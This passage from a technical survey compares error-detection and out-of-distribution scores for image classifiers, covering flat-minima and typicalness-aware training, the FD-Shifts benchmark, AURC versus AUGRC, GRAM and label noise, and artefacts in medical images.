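| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.76 | 2.28 | 93.14% | 95.71% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 89.05 | 67.08 | 84.91% | 87.38% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 46.84 | 36.99 | 88.50% | 89.91% |

Some of the improvement on CIFAR-100 comes from a better classifier, since the ResNet-110's accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.6%. Excess AURC corrects for this by subtracting the lowest AURC that a classifier of the same accuracy could have. It fell from 49.71 to 34.55, so about two thirds of the improvement comes from better ranking. On CIFAR-10, accuracy barely changed, and nearly all of the improvement comes from better ranking.

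The advantage held under covariate shift. The ResNet-110's error AUROC, averaged over 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, rose from 79.92% to 85.20% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.39% to 80.56% on CIFAR-100.

Zhu and colleagues also claim that flat minima improve OOD detection, and they argue theoretically that flatness brings a network closer to the ideal classifier, which should help both rules. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. With MSP as the score, the ResNet-110's outlier AUROC rose from 89.85% to 93.83%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 74.21% to 72.92% for the ResNet-110 and by more than five points for the DenseNet, but rose for the WideResNet. Using energy instead of MSP on the flat networks raised outlier AUROC for every network on both datasets. Flat-minima training thus consistently helps detect errors, but an operator who also expects new objects may still want a separate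 score for them.

### Typicalness-aware learning

*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) attributes overconfidence to training images whose labels describe them poorly. Its example is a figure with a horse's head and a human body, labelled "horse". A person might give "horse" a probability of about 50%, but the network learns to answer "horse" with 95% confidence.

The direction of a logit vector determines which class the network predicts, and its length determines how extreme the probabilities are. Logit normalisation fixes one length for all images, whereas typicalness-aware learning sets a different length for each training image so that atypical images influence the direction less.

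To decide how odd an image is, the method computes the mean and variance of its features. It compares them with a running list of up to 20,000 pairs from images that the network recently classified correctly, and finds the closest match. Rescaling the distances within each batch gives a typicalness $\tau$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most typical. The length is then

$$T(\tau) = T_{\min} + (1 - \tau)(T_{\max} - T_{\min})$$

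with bounds of 10 and 100. Suppose there are two classes, and an image's direction favours the correct one by 0.1. At length 10 the logits differ by 1, the network gives that class 73%, and the loss still pushes for a better direction. At length 100 they differ by 10, the probability is above 99.99%, and the loss is already close to zero. An atypical image can therefore satisfy the loss while its direction stays near the boundary between "horse" and "human".

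The full loss combines this term with the ordinary loss, which gets more weight on atypical images. After training, the system's confidence is the cosine of the angle between the logit vector and the axis of the predicted class. This depends only on the vector's direction, and the system no longer measures typicalness.

The paper tests each method on errors among ordinary images, and then on an even mix of ordinary images and outliers, where the detector has to reject both errors and outliers. These are the results for a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the outliers:

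| Method | AURC, ordinary images | AUROC, ordinary images | AURC, mix | AUROC, mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 99.83 | 84.07% | 376.42 | 84.00% |
| Logit normalisation | 125.59 | 79.71% | 356.88 | 87.80% |
| Typicalness-aware | 90.60 | 85.36% | 347.72 | 87.89% |
| Flat minima | 69.83 | 87.15% | 345.37 | 84.86% |
| Both together | 73.16 | 85.51% | 320.73 | 88.48% |

Unlike logit normalisation, typicalness-aware learning improves on MSP in every column. Flat-minima training alone does better on ordinary images, and adding typicalness-aware learning makes the result there slightly worse, but the combination has the lowest AURC when outliers are mixed in. The WideResNet and the DenseNet show the same pattern for AURC, although on the WideResNet logit normalisation has the highest AUROC on the mix, at 92.03%. A team that expects only known classes therefore has little reason to add typicalness-aware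 learning to flat-minima training.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, typicalness-aware learning reduced AURC on ordinary images from 72.73 to 64.66, and error AUROC rose from 86.18% to 87.11%.

### How well the finding has held up

Later measurements mostly show that scores built for outliers rank errors badly. In the same ImageNet test, energy beat MSP at detecting pictures of textures, by 90.47% to 87.21%, but its AUROC for errors was only 75.81%. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) also reports that MSP detected errors better than energy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. With a ResNet-18, MSP's AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions was 79.15%, compared with 76.67% for the maximum logit and 75.52% for energy. MSP beat both on each type of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital). *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) still describes an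 MSP threshold as a strong baseline whose main weakness is overconfidence.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) provides the broadest confirmation, from detectors run on 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. Three of the detectors show how much the two tasks can differ: MSP, the nearest-neighbour distance, and GRAM, which uses statistics from layers throughout the network.

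| Score | Right against wrong predictions | Correctly classified images against outliers | Misclassified images against outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.75% | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.15% | 89.13% | 83.96% |
| GRAM | 50.03% | 89.67% | 89.66% |

GRAM detects outliers well, but for an image from a known class, its score is practically useless for judging whether the prediction is right. The density-ratio rule in the one-dimensional example had a similar weakness. It flagged 481 known inputs, all of them correctly classified. MSP gives low confidence to both misclassified images and outliers, so it has trouble telling them apart and scores lower on OOD benchmarks.

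Other results limit the finding. *RAT* (2025), a paper on misclassification detection, reports that ODIN slightly beat the softmax baseline at finding errors on CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-110, ODIN's AUROC was 85.13% and the baseline's was 84.62%. Zhu and colleagues had measured 68.95% for ODIN and 84.91% for the baseline. ODIN divides the logits by a constant before applying softmax, and Zhu and colleagues set that constant to 1,000. A different setting could explain the gap, so their ODIN figures may reflect that setting more than the method.

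Logit normalisation also did not harm error detection on a vision transformer. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* fine-tuned a pre-trained DeiT-Small on CIFAR-100 and found an error AUROC of 89.16% with logit normalisation and 88.88% with MSP, a difference within the spread of repeated runs. The harm on the three convolutional networks may therefore depend on the architecture or the pre-training.

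Training on outliers can also improve error detection. OpenMix, an earlier method from some of the flat-minima researchers, gives the network an extra "reject" class and transforms the outlier images before using them. In the *RAT* experiments, with 300,000 extra images, it raised a WideResNet's AUROC for error detection on CIFAR-100 from 86.65% to 90.18%. But it can make outlier detection worse. For the ResNet-110 in the typicalness experiments, OpenMix improved error detection from 84.07% to 85.25%, but its AUROC for detecting house numbers fell from 74.55% to 69.27%.

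## Large comparisons of detectors: finding novelty and finding errors

Teams often choose a detector from a published ranking, and most rankings measure how well detectors find novelty. These rankings can mislead teams that need to find errors, because in most large benchmarks since 2022, different detectors did best at the two tasks, as the conflict between Chow's rule and the density-ratio rule would suggest.

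### A failure label instead of an outlier label

OOD detection, misclassification detection, uncertainty estimation and selective classification (in which a classifier may decline to answer) all aim to catch a classifier's failures. But each field had its own tests and baselines, so nobody knew which methods worked best overall. Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to compare methods across the four fields.

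Jaeger and colleagues object mainly to the outlier label, which OOD tests give to an image regardless of what the classifier predicts. FD-Shifts instead uses a failure label, which depends only on whether the prediction is wrong. Averly and Chao use the same criterion. Jaeger and colleagues accept the outlier label where there is no classifier to monitor, for example when engineers search unlabelled data for oddities.

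### A risk-coverage curve from ten predictions

FD-Shifts scores each method by what would happen if a system accepted only its most confident predictions. Suppose we sort a classifier's ten predictions from most to least confident, and only the fifth and sixth are wrong. The system could accept only the first prediction, the first two, and so on up to all ten.

| Predictions accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
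|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong among them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 33% | 29% | 25% | 22% | 20% |

Plotting the bottom row against coverage, from 10% to 100%, gives the risk-coverage curve. AURC is the area under it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) computes it as a plain average of the selective risks:

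$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{e_k}{k}$$

Here $e_k$ is the number of errors among the $k$ most confident predictions. The ten predictions give 0.149, or 149 in thousandths. At a randomly chosen coverage, then, about 15% of the accepted predictions would be wrong on average. Placing the two errors last would give 31, the best possible value for this classifier, and a random order would give 200 on average.

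Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC because it also falls when the classifier makes fewer errors. Many methods change the classifier, which changes the errors they have to find. A method that adds some easily detected errors can therefore achieve a better AUROC for errors while making the system worse.

A milder case in their results involves ConfidNet, which trains an extra module to estimate the probability of the true class. It had a better AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the probabilities. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, dropout's AURC was 67.0, compared with 72.7 for ConfidNet, so it would let fewer errors through.

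### MSP and the Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer

FD-Shifts tests scores on ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and new classes. The table compares MSP with the Mahalanobis distance, then a leading OOD method, on a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. The values are AURC in thousandths.

| Training data | Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
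| CAMELYON tissue slides | Slides from another hospital | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| iWildCam wildlife pictures | Cameras in new places | 70.6 | 170 |
| CIFAR-100, grouped into broad classes | Unseen members of the known groups | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| SVHN, with 40% of the digits held out | Known and held-out digits | 147 | 124 |
| CIFAR-100 | Known classes and CIFAR-10 objects | 238 | 219 |
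| iWildCam, with 40% of the classes held out | Known and held-out classes | 267 | 360 |

MSP performs best on the first four tests, in which every image has a correct label on the classifier's list. In the CIFAR-100 test with broad classes, a network might learn "fish" from pictures without sharks and then have to classify a shark. Averaged over all coverages, 7.0% of the predictions that MSP accepts are wrong, compared with 15.8% for the Mahalanobis distance. MSP also performs best on all six ordinary test sets.

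This is probably because slides from another hospital look different from the training slides whether the classifier gets them right or wrong, so distance separates hospitals more than it separates errors. MSP depends on how much more probability the network assigns to one label than to the others, which is more closely related to whether the label is right. For CAMELYON, Jaeger and colleagues used the same learning rate and dropout setting with both scores, so the gap should come almost entirely from the ranking. The settings differed in the SVHN test and the CIFAR-100 test with broad classes, so the accuracy of the classifiers may also have contributed.

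The Mahalanobis distance performs best on the held-out digits. Every label the classifier gives a held-out digit is wrong, so detecting a novel digit is the same as detecting an error. FD-Shifts also removes misclassified images of known classes from its new-class tests, so the results measure only how well a score separates new objects from correct predictions. A detector is therefore not penalized in these tests for missing errors on known classes.

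MSP still does much better than the Mahalanobis distance on the held-out wildlife classes, so a distance-based score is not always better at detecting new classes. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that features pre-trained on ImageNet may be too far removed from the wildlife pictures. That could explain the poor result, because the Mahalanobis distance depends entirely on those features.

No method from the literature beat softmax baselines across the benchmark's realistic range of failures. OOD methods did best on new classes from very different images, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. They mostly lost that advantage when the new classes resembled the known ones.

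Rounding can make MSP look worse than it is. A confident network may produce logits so far apart that the computer rounds the top probability to exactly 1, and MSP then can't rank those predictions. With the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, standard 32-bit arithmetic caused rounding errors on 82% of the images. MSP's AUROC for errors was 85.9%, compared with 94.9% in 64-bit arithmetic, and its AURC was 3.48 instead of 0.95. The Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 1.48, so it would have beaten MSP in 32-bit arithmetic but not in 64-bit. Some earlier comparisons on transformers may have underrated MSP for this reason.

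### Why AURC punishes a few confident errors so heavily

Three of the four researchers behind FD-Shifts later co-wrote a criticism of AURC, the measure it had recommended. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that AURC gives far too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking. If the most confident prediction is wrong, the selective risk starts at 100% and then falls to 50%, 33% and 25% as correct predictions are added, so that one error raises the whole left side of the curve.

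Their replacement divides the accepted errors by the number of all predictions instead of the number accepted. They call this the generalised risk, and its average over all coverages is the AUGRC (area under the generalised risk-coverage curve):

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{e_k}{n}$$

The generalised risk is the chance, before the system decides whether to accept a prediction, that the prediction will be both wrong and accepted. The table gives both areas, in thousandths, for different positions of the two errors among the ten predictions.

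| Positions of the two errors | AUROC for errors | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th and 6th | 50% | 149 | 110 |
| 1st and 10th | 50% | 303 | 110 |
| 4th and 5th | 37.5% | 194 | 130 |

The first two orders have the same AUROC and classifier accuracy, but the second has twice the AURC of the first. The third order ranks errors worse than the second but has a better AURC. AUGRC is the same for the first two orders and worse for the third.

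The imbalance grows with the size of the test set. Among 10,000 predictions, an error ranked first adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one ranked in the middle, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

For a large test set and a classifier with accuracy $a$, Traub and colleagues derive

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\, a (1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

where AUROC is the one for right against wrong predictions. A better ranking and a more accurate classifier both always lower AUGRC. The second term is what a perfect ranking would leave, so subtracting it isolates the quality of the ranking. Excess AURC, which Zhu and colleagues used to separate better ranking from better accuracy in their flat-minima results, was meant to do the same. Traub and colleagues point to earlier work showing that it still depends on accuracy, so the estimate that two thirds of the improvement on CIFAR-100 came from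 ranking is only rough.

They also found a real case on CIFAR-10. One method gave a more accurate classifier and ranked its errors better than another, but AURC gave the other a better score. The more accurate classifier made 446 errors, and four of them, near the top of its ranking, caused the large early peaks in its curve. Both methods' most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test labels. Switching to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

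AUGRC seems the better measure for ranking methods in general. Selective risk at a fixed threshold is still the right figure for a patient who wants to know how often accepted diagnoses are wrong. There is also good reason to focus on errors among the most confident predictions if a system will only ever accept the most confident fifth. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only the relevant range in such cases.

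### Separating new objects from the classifier's mistakes

A detector may give high anomaly scores both to new objects and to known objects that the classifier misclassifies. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) measured how often this happens by splitting the usual OOD test in two. They compared new objects separately with correctly classified and misclassified images of known classes.

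Researchers tested detectors on classifiers trained on unreliable labels, such as those from hurried crowd workers. They trained 396 classifiers, using three architectures and 22 sets of clean or noisy labels, and ran 20 detectors on each. With only 9% of the CIFAR-10 training labels wrong, the median AUROC for detecting new objects fell by more than 5%.

The split explains much of this fall. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, the ordinary AUROC is a weighted average of the two parts:

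$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct vs new}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong vs new}}$$

A hypothetical detector that scores 95% on the first part and 50% on the second has an overall AUROC of 93% when the classifier is 95% accurate, but only 77% when it is 60% accurate. The detector is the same in both cases, but the less accurate classifier misclassifies more images, and the detector can't tell those from new objects.

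MSP behaved much like this, with a median AUROC of about 50% for separating mistakes from new objects, however accurate the classifier was. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of at least 60%: GRAM, ViM, and two versions of the Mahalanobis distance. Earlier researchers had found that OOD detection tends to be better with more accurate classifiers, and some had concluded that improving the classifier would improve the detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that much of the link may instead arise because a better classifier makes fewer of the mistakes that are hard to tell from new objects.

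They regard this confusion as a limitation of OOD detectors, but at the end of the paper they ask whether users want detectors not to flag mistakes on known classes. The answer depends on what happens to flagged images. If they all go to the same human reviewer, confusing a misclassified dog with a new animal does little harm. But a team that collects images of new animals to add classes would waste time on the misclassified dogs.

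### What GRAM computes

GRAM was the best detector overall in the label-noise study. Its inventors, Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, looked at which patterns occur together inside a network. Each layer of a convolutional network produces many channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers showing where in the picture the network found one pattern. For every pair of channels $i$ and $j$ in a layer, GRAM multiplies their values $F$ at each position $p$ and adds the products:

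$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_{ip} F_{jp}$$

Suppose one channel has the values 1, 2 and 0 at three positions, and another has 0, 3 and 1. Their entry is $0 + 6 + 0 = 6$. Other researchers use such sums to describe the texture and style of pictures. GRAM also repeats the calculation with the values raised to powers up to ten, which emphasises the strongest responses.

To set up the detector, an engineer runs the training images through the network and stores the lowest and highest value of each entry for each predicted class. A new image then gets a penalty for every entry outside the range for its predicted class. If training images classified as "dog" gave values from 2 to 5, an entry of 6 in a new image classified as "dog" adds $(6-5)/5 = 0.2$. The method adds up the penalties in each layer, divides each layer's total by its average on ordinary validation images, and sums the results. The method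 resembles the box monitor Outside-the-Box, but it checks correlations throughout the network instead of features near the output.

Sastry and Oore reasoned that an image labelled "dog" is suspicious if the network's activity is unlike its activity for other dogs. They found the early layers most useful, which respond mainly to simple patterns such as textures. A photograph of a cat misclassified as a dog usually has the textures of an ordinary photograph, which may be why GRAM gives it a low penalty, although the comparison with other dogs might be expected to reveal the error. They also report that GRAM does poorly when the new classes look like the known ones, as with CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10.

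### When 50% is a good result

Krumpl and colleagues applied the same split to their 56 ResNet-50 networks, using 21 detectors and eight sets of images from new classes. These images ranged from animals that resemble ImageNet classes to handwritten digits and artificial patterns. SCALE, which rescales the network's features before computing an energy score, had the best average rank for detecting novelty, at 5.15. GRAM came second at 6.54, and MSP ranked much lower.

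MSP detected errors with an AUROC of about 85%, compared with 50% for GRAM. However, GRAM separated new objects equally well from correctly classified inputs and misclassified ones (about 89.7%), while MSP did much worse at separating new objects from misclassified inputs.

For a pure novelty detector, 50% is the ideal result on errors. A perfect one would give every known object a score of 0 and every new object a score of 1. Right and wrong predictions on known objects would then always tie, so its AUROC for errors would be exactly 50%. Random scores would also get 50%, so the evidence that GRAM is a good detector is its 89.7%. The 50% means that GRAM's ability to find new objects will not suffer just because the classifier makes more mistakes.

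For a team looking for errors, the same 50% is a serious defect. The standard ResNet-50 in the study gets about 24% of ordinary ImageNet photographs wrong. Suppose the team has 10,000 such photographs and time to check 1,000. If GRAM's ranking is unrelated to errors from top to bottom, checking the 1,000 most anomalous photographs would find about 240 errors, the same as checking 1,000 at random.

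Many systems need to reject every wrong prediction, whether the object is new or known. The table gives estimates of the AUROC for this task, based on the averages that Krumpl and colleagues report and the assumption that the classifier misclassifies 24% of known objects.

| Score | No new objects | One new object per ten known | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8% | 86.5% | 89.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2% | 70.8% | 84.1% |
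| GRAM | 50.0% | 61.7% | 82.0% |

MSP leads the other two methods in every column. It best separates correct predictions from known errors and, by a small margin, from new objects. On an ordinary OOD benchmark, the order reverses. For a network with 76% accuracy, the weighted average of MSP's two parts is about 85%, compared with 88% for nearest neighbours and 90% for GRAM.

MSP's lead over GRAM on new objects is only about one percentage point, and the table leaves out the other 18 detectors, some of which may do better. The MSP score also does not show which rejected images contain something new, so a system that has to treat new objects and doubtful predictions differently needs a second score.

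Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors such as nearest neighbours, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis distance for networks that have had advanced training or strong regularisation, because these detectors are more stable across training methods. This is sound advice for finding new objects, but nearest neighbours and GRAM are much worse than MSP at finding errors.

The study also suggests that a more accurate classifier does not always bring better novelty detection. Averaged over the detectors, AUROC for new objects rose with classifier accuracy up to the standard network's 76%, then fell slightly among networks with more advanced training. Some of that training makes features more compact and the largest logits more alike, which increases the overlap between known and new objects. A team that upgrades its classifier could therefore make fewer classification errors but miss more new objects.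 The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either one alone.

GRAM's results may not carry over to other architectures. Krumpl and colleagues used only ResNet-50 networks in their main study, though a small additional test on vision transformers supported their main findings. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that GRAM worked best on a ResNet-18 and often did worse than guessing on the other two architectures, a compact transformer and an MLP-Mixer.

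### Does the winner depend on the network?

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on a convolutional network (VGG-13) and a fine-tuned vision transformer. They varied the training method and used four sets of known classes, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They ranked the scores by AURC and by AUGRC, and looked for groups of leading scores that a statistical test could not separate.

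They tested errors and novelty separately. For errors, they ranked only ordinary test images. For novelty, they compared new objects with correctly classified images, so that flagging ordinary mistakes neither helped nor hurt any score. They also sorted the sets of new objects into near, middle and far by how different the images were, as measured with CLIP.

| Task | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on the vision transformer |
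|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | MSP and similar probability scores | MSP and similar probability scores |
| Near novelty | Energy and the largest logit | No single family |
| Middle novelty | Energy and scores based on feature geometry | Mostly one reconstruction score |
| Far novelty | Scores based on feature geometry | Mostly residual scores, including ViM |

Simple probability scores were best at detecting errors on both networks. Which scores detected novelty best depended on the network and on how different the new objects were. Reconstruction scores measure how much of a feature vector is lost when it is rebuilt from the main directions of the training features. These scores and residual scores both worked much better on the transformer than on VGG-13.

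Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trace the difference to neural collapse, in which the features of a well-trained network tend to cluster tightly by class and the class means line up with the weights of the last layer. VGG-13 showed strong collapse, and scores based on class means and boundaries did well on it. Collapse was weak in the fine-tuned transformers, where the features outside the main class structure were more useful for detecting new objects.

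This suggested a way to choose a novelty detector without any examples of new objects. The researchers measured collapse in eight ways on the VGG-13 networks and trained a simple model to predict which scores would do well. They then used its predictions to shortlist scores for each network in a set of ResNet-18 networks. The gap in AUGRC between the best shortlisted score and the best of all 22 scores was 55–80% smaller than the gap when the strongest single score was used on every network.

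Part of that advantage comes from using several scores, since the best of about eight will often beat one fixed choice. In a fairer comparison, the predicted shortlists still beat random ones of the same size when the model selected from all 22 scores. On 47 ImageNet networks and on the fine-tuned transformers, however, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones. A team with one of those networks would still need to test novelty detectors on examples of new objects. For errors, it could reasonably start with MSP and check it on labelled images.

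## Medical images: when unusualness predicts error, when it does not, and when it is the finding

Classifiers do make more mistakes on unusual inputs, on average, even though anomaly scores rank individual errors poorly. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, measured this tendency. They define the atypicality of an input $x$ as

$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(x \mid y)$$

so an image is atypical if it would be rare in every class. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so they estimate them with the same Gaussian model as the Mahalanobis score, and atypicality ranks images in the same order as that score. Unlike most users of the score, Yuksekgonul and colleagues don't try to divide images into in-distribution and OOD. A rare member of a known class can also be atypical, as a penguin is among birds.

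### How accuracy and overconfidence change with atypicality

A well-calibrated network is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. To measure calibration error, Yuksekgonul and colleagues sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving fuller bins more weight. They did this separately for five equal groups of test images, from the most to the least typical. The table gives the error in percentage points.

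| Network and dataset | Most typical fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Least typical fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 14.2 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 10.1 | 25.7 | 37.1 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all the miscalibration was in the least typical fifth of images. Even among images with similar confidence, the networks were less accurate and more overconfident on the atypical ones, so atypicality adds information that confidence alone does not provide. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also prove, for a simple two-class model with Gaussian data, that overconfidence grows with atypicality and that the effect is stronger with less training data.

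Average accuracy can drop on atypical inputs even though most of them are still classified correctly. In a text experiment in the same paper, the language model Alpaca-7B judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Its accuracy was 88.7% in the most typical quarter of reviews, then 85.1%, 79.5% and finally 75.6% in the least typical quarter. A detector that flagged the least typical quarter would have an error precision of 24.4% and an error recall of about 34%, so about three in four flagged reviews would be correctly classified and about two thirds of the errors would be missed.

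Classifiers can be much less accurate on rare classes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested networks trained on many images of some classes and few of others. On a version of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 92.7% for the most common fifth of test images to 58.4% for the rarest. On a version of ImageNet, it fell from 71.6% to 11.3%. However, these groups depend on the true class, which an operator doesn't know when an image arrives. An image from a rare class also need not look unusual.

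### Skin lesions across skin tones

To make use of atypicality, Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjust the network's probabilities after training:

$$\log P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \phi(a(x)) \log P(y \mid x) + S_y + \text{constant}$$

The factor $\phi$ depends on atypicality and controls how much weight the network's own probabilities get. Each class also has a fixed score $S_y$. A set of labelled images determines $\phi$ and $S_y$. When $\phi$ is small, the class scores matter more, so the method can change the predicted class as well as the confidence.

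They tested this on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 clinical photographs of skin conditions, labelled by skin tone on a six-point scale. The classifier assigned each photograph to one of nine kinds of condition. For comparison, they used temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, and a version with a separate constant for each group of skin tones.

With the atypicality method, accuracy in the worst group was 69%, higher than the 63% that the other two methods reached in their best group. Its worst calibration error was 7.2 percentage points, close to the others' best of 6.2. The method didn't require skin tone information. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that it beat the group-specific version because some groups had too few images for a good fit, with only 555 for the two darkest tones together.

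The accuracy gain may come more from the class scores than from atypicality, because the class scores can change which class ranks first and temperature scaling can't. About 66% of the photographs show inflammatory conditions, so a program that always answered "inflammatory" would be right about as often as these classifiers. Testing a version with class scores but no atypicality term would show how much each part contributes. As it stands, the experiment is better evidence for adjusting confidence than for using an anomaly flag to find misdiagnosed patients.

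### Six medical datasets where softmax was hard to beat

Poor calibration and poor error detection are also separate problems. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, illustrate this with two simulated models that make identical predictions. The first model's confidence is the true chance $p$ that each prediction is right, and the second's is $0.9 + 0.1p$. The second is badly overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.45 compared with 0.02 for the first. But both rank the predictions in the same order, so both separate correct predictions from errors with an AUROC of 82%.

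Their main experiment compared nine confidence scores on six datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT slices, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. They added no anomalous images, since most images in a clinic should be ordinary and every classifier gets some of those wrong. Where possible, they applied every score to the same trained network, so that differences in classifier accuracy wouldn't affect the comparison.

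Two of the scores use distances between features. DUQ measures the distance to each class's centre and had done well at OOD detection. TrustScore divides the distance to the nearest training image of any other class by the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class. This ratio measures how much closer the image is to its predicted class than to any other, which is more relevant to the label than distance alone.

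None of the scores consistently beat plain softmax confidence. TrustScore worked well on some datasets but did much worse than softmax on the kidney cells and the chest X-rays, where the network's features separated the classes less cleanly. The result for DUQ is harder to interpret because the method requires its own training and the researchers struggled to tune it. Its classifier was only 56% accurate on breast ultrasound, compared with 74% for the ordinary network. Averaging several networks improved accuracy on every dataset but didn't consistently make the remaining errors easier to find.

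Softmax was a strong baseline for detecting errors but did not catch them reliably. Its AUROC was above 75% on all six datasets, yet at a threshold that rejected 20% of correct predictions, it accepted a large share of the errors on most datasets.

These results are compatible with those of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who found atypicality informative among images that already had similar confidence. Bernhardt and colleagues tested each score by itself, and a score that cannot replace softmax can still add information to it. Replacing softmax with distance can also do harm under a real shift, as it did on the CAMELYON slides from another hospital.

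### Rulers, annotations and ink

Medical images often contain objects or markings that have no bearing on the diagnosis. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) studied rulers in photographs of skin lesions and written annotations on breast ultrasound images. They trained classifiers only on images without these artefacts and tested them on 478 images with artefacts. The artefacts don't change the true diagnosis, so this is a covariate shift.

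The table gives the AUROC of two scores for separating images with artefacts from clean ones and for separating wrong diagnoses from right ones.

| Images and network | MSP, artefacts | MSP, errors | Mahalanobis, artefacts | Mahalanobis, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 49.3% | 64.0% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Skin, VGG-16 | 51.9% | 62.0% | 72.5% | 57.8% |
| Breast, ResNet-18 | 55.8% | 66.3% | 77.1% | 52.7% |
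| Breast, VGG-16 | 52.4% | 62.4% | 72.5% | 52.2% |

The Mahalanobis distance was much better at finding artefacts than MSP, which could hardly detect them. MSP was better at finding errors, although its AUROC of 62–66% is still poor, and its lead was under two points on the skin images with a ResNet-18. On breast ultrasound, the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing at finding errors.

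Anthony and Kamnitsas then covered each artefact by hand with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and ran the classifier again. If the diagnosis stayed the same, the artefact had probably not affected it. In other cases, removing the artefact corrected a wrong diagnosis or made a correct one wrong. They also found that an artefact could raise the classifier's confidence, perhaps because it resembled a pattern associated with one of the diagnoses in the training images. This helps explain why MSP missed so many artefacts.

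Counting errors can miss a problem with the diagnoses that were right only with the artefact. After the researchers rejected the predictions with the lowest MSP, these diagnoses made up a larger share of the remaining predictions on images with artefacts. If we judge flags only by whether they catch errors, flagging one of these diagnoses is a false alarm. But a classifier that gets the right answer because of a ruler may fail at a clinic that uses rulers differently, so the flag could be useful even though the prediction is correct.

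Most artefact benchmarks define OOD without reference to the diagnosis. *DIsoN* (2025), for instance, counts X-rays with pacemakers, skin images with rulers and ultrasound images with text as OOD. Medical benchmarks, like general ones, differ on whether images with covariate shift count as OOD. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) describes the full-spectrum convention, which treats shifted images as in-distribution, whereas *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) counts images from other devices, protocols or populations as OOD.

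Some artefacts do change the diagnosis, and these can be the harder ones to detect. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* tested a classifier of malignant and benign skin lesions on pictures with ink markings in different colours. Purple ink cut accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9. Yet most detectors were worse at detecting these colours than red ink, which looks more like a lesion. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black.

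The correlation between how much damage an ink did and how easily the Mahalanobis distance detected it was only 0.39, based on a handful of ink colours. The paper attributes this partly to the distance itself, which discounts high-variance directions, where differences in ink colour mostly moved the features. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap between colours.

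Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, found that the best network layer for computing the distance depended on the type of artefact. A detector that a hospital tunes on pacemakers may therefore be poor at detecting other artefacts.

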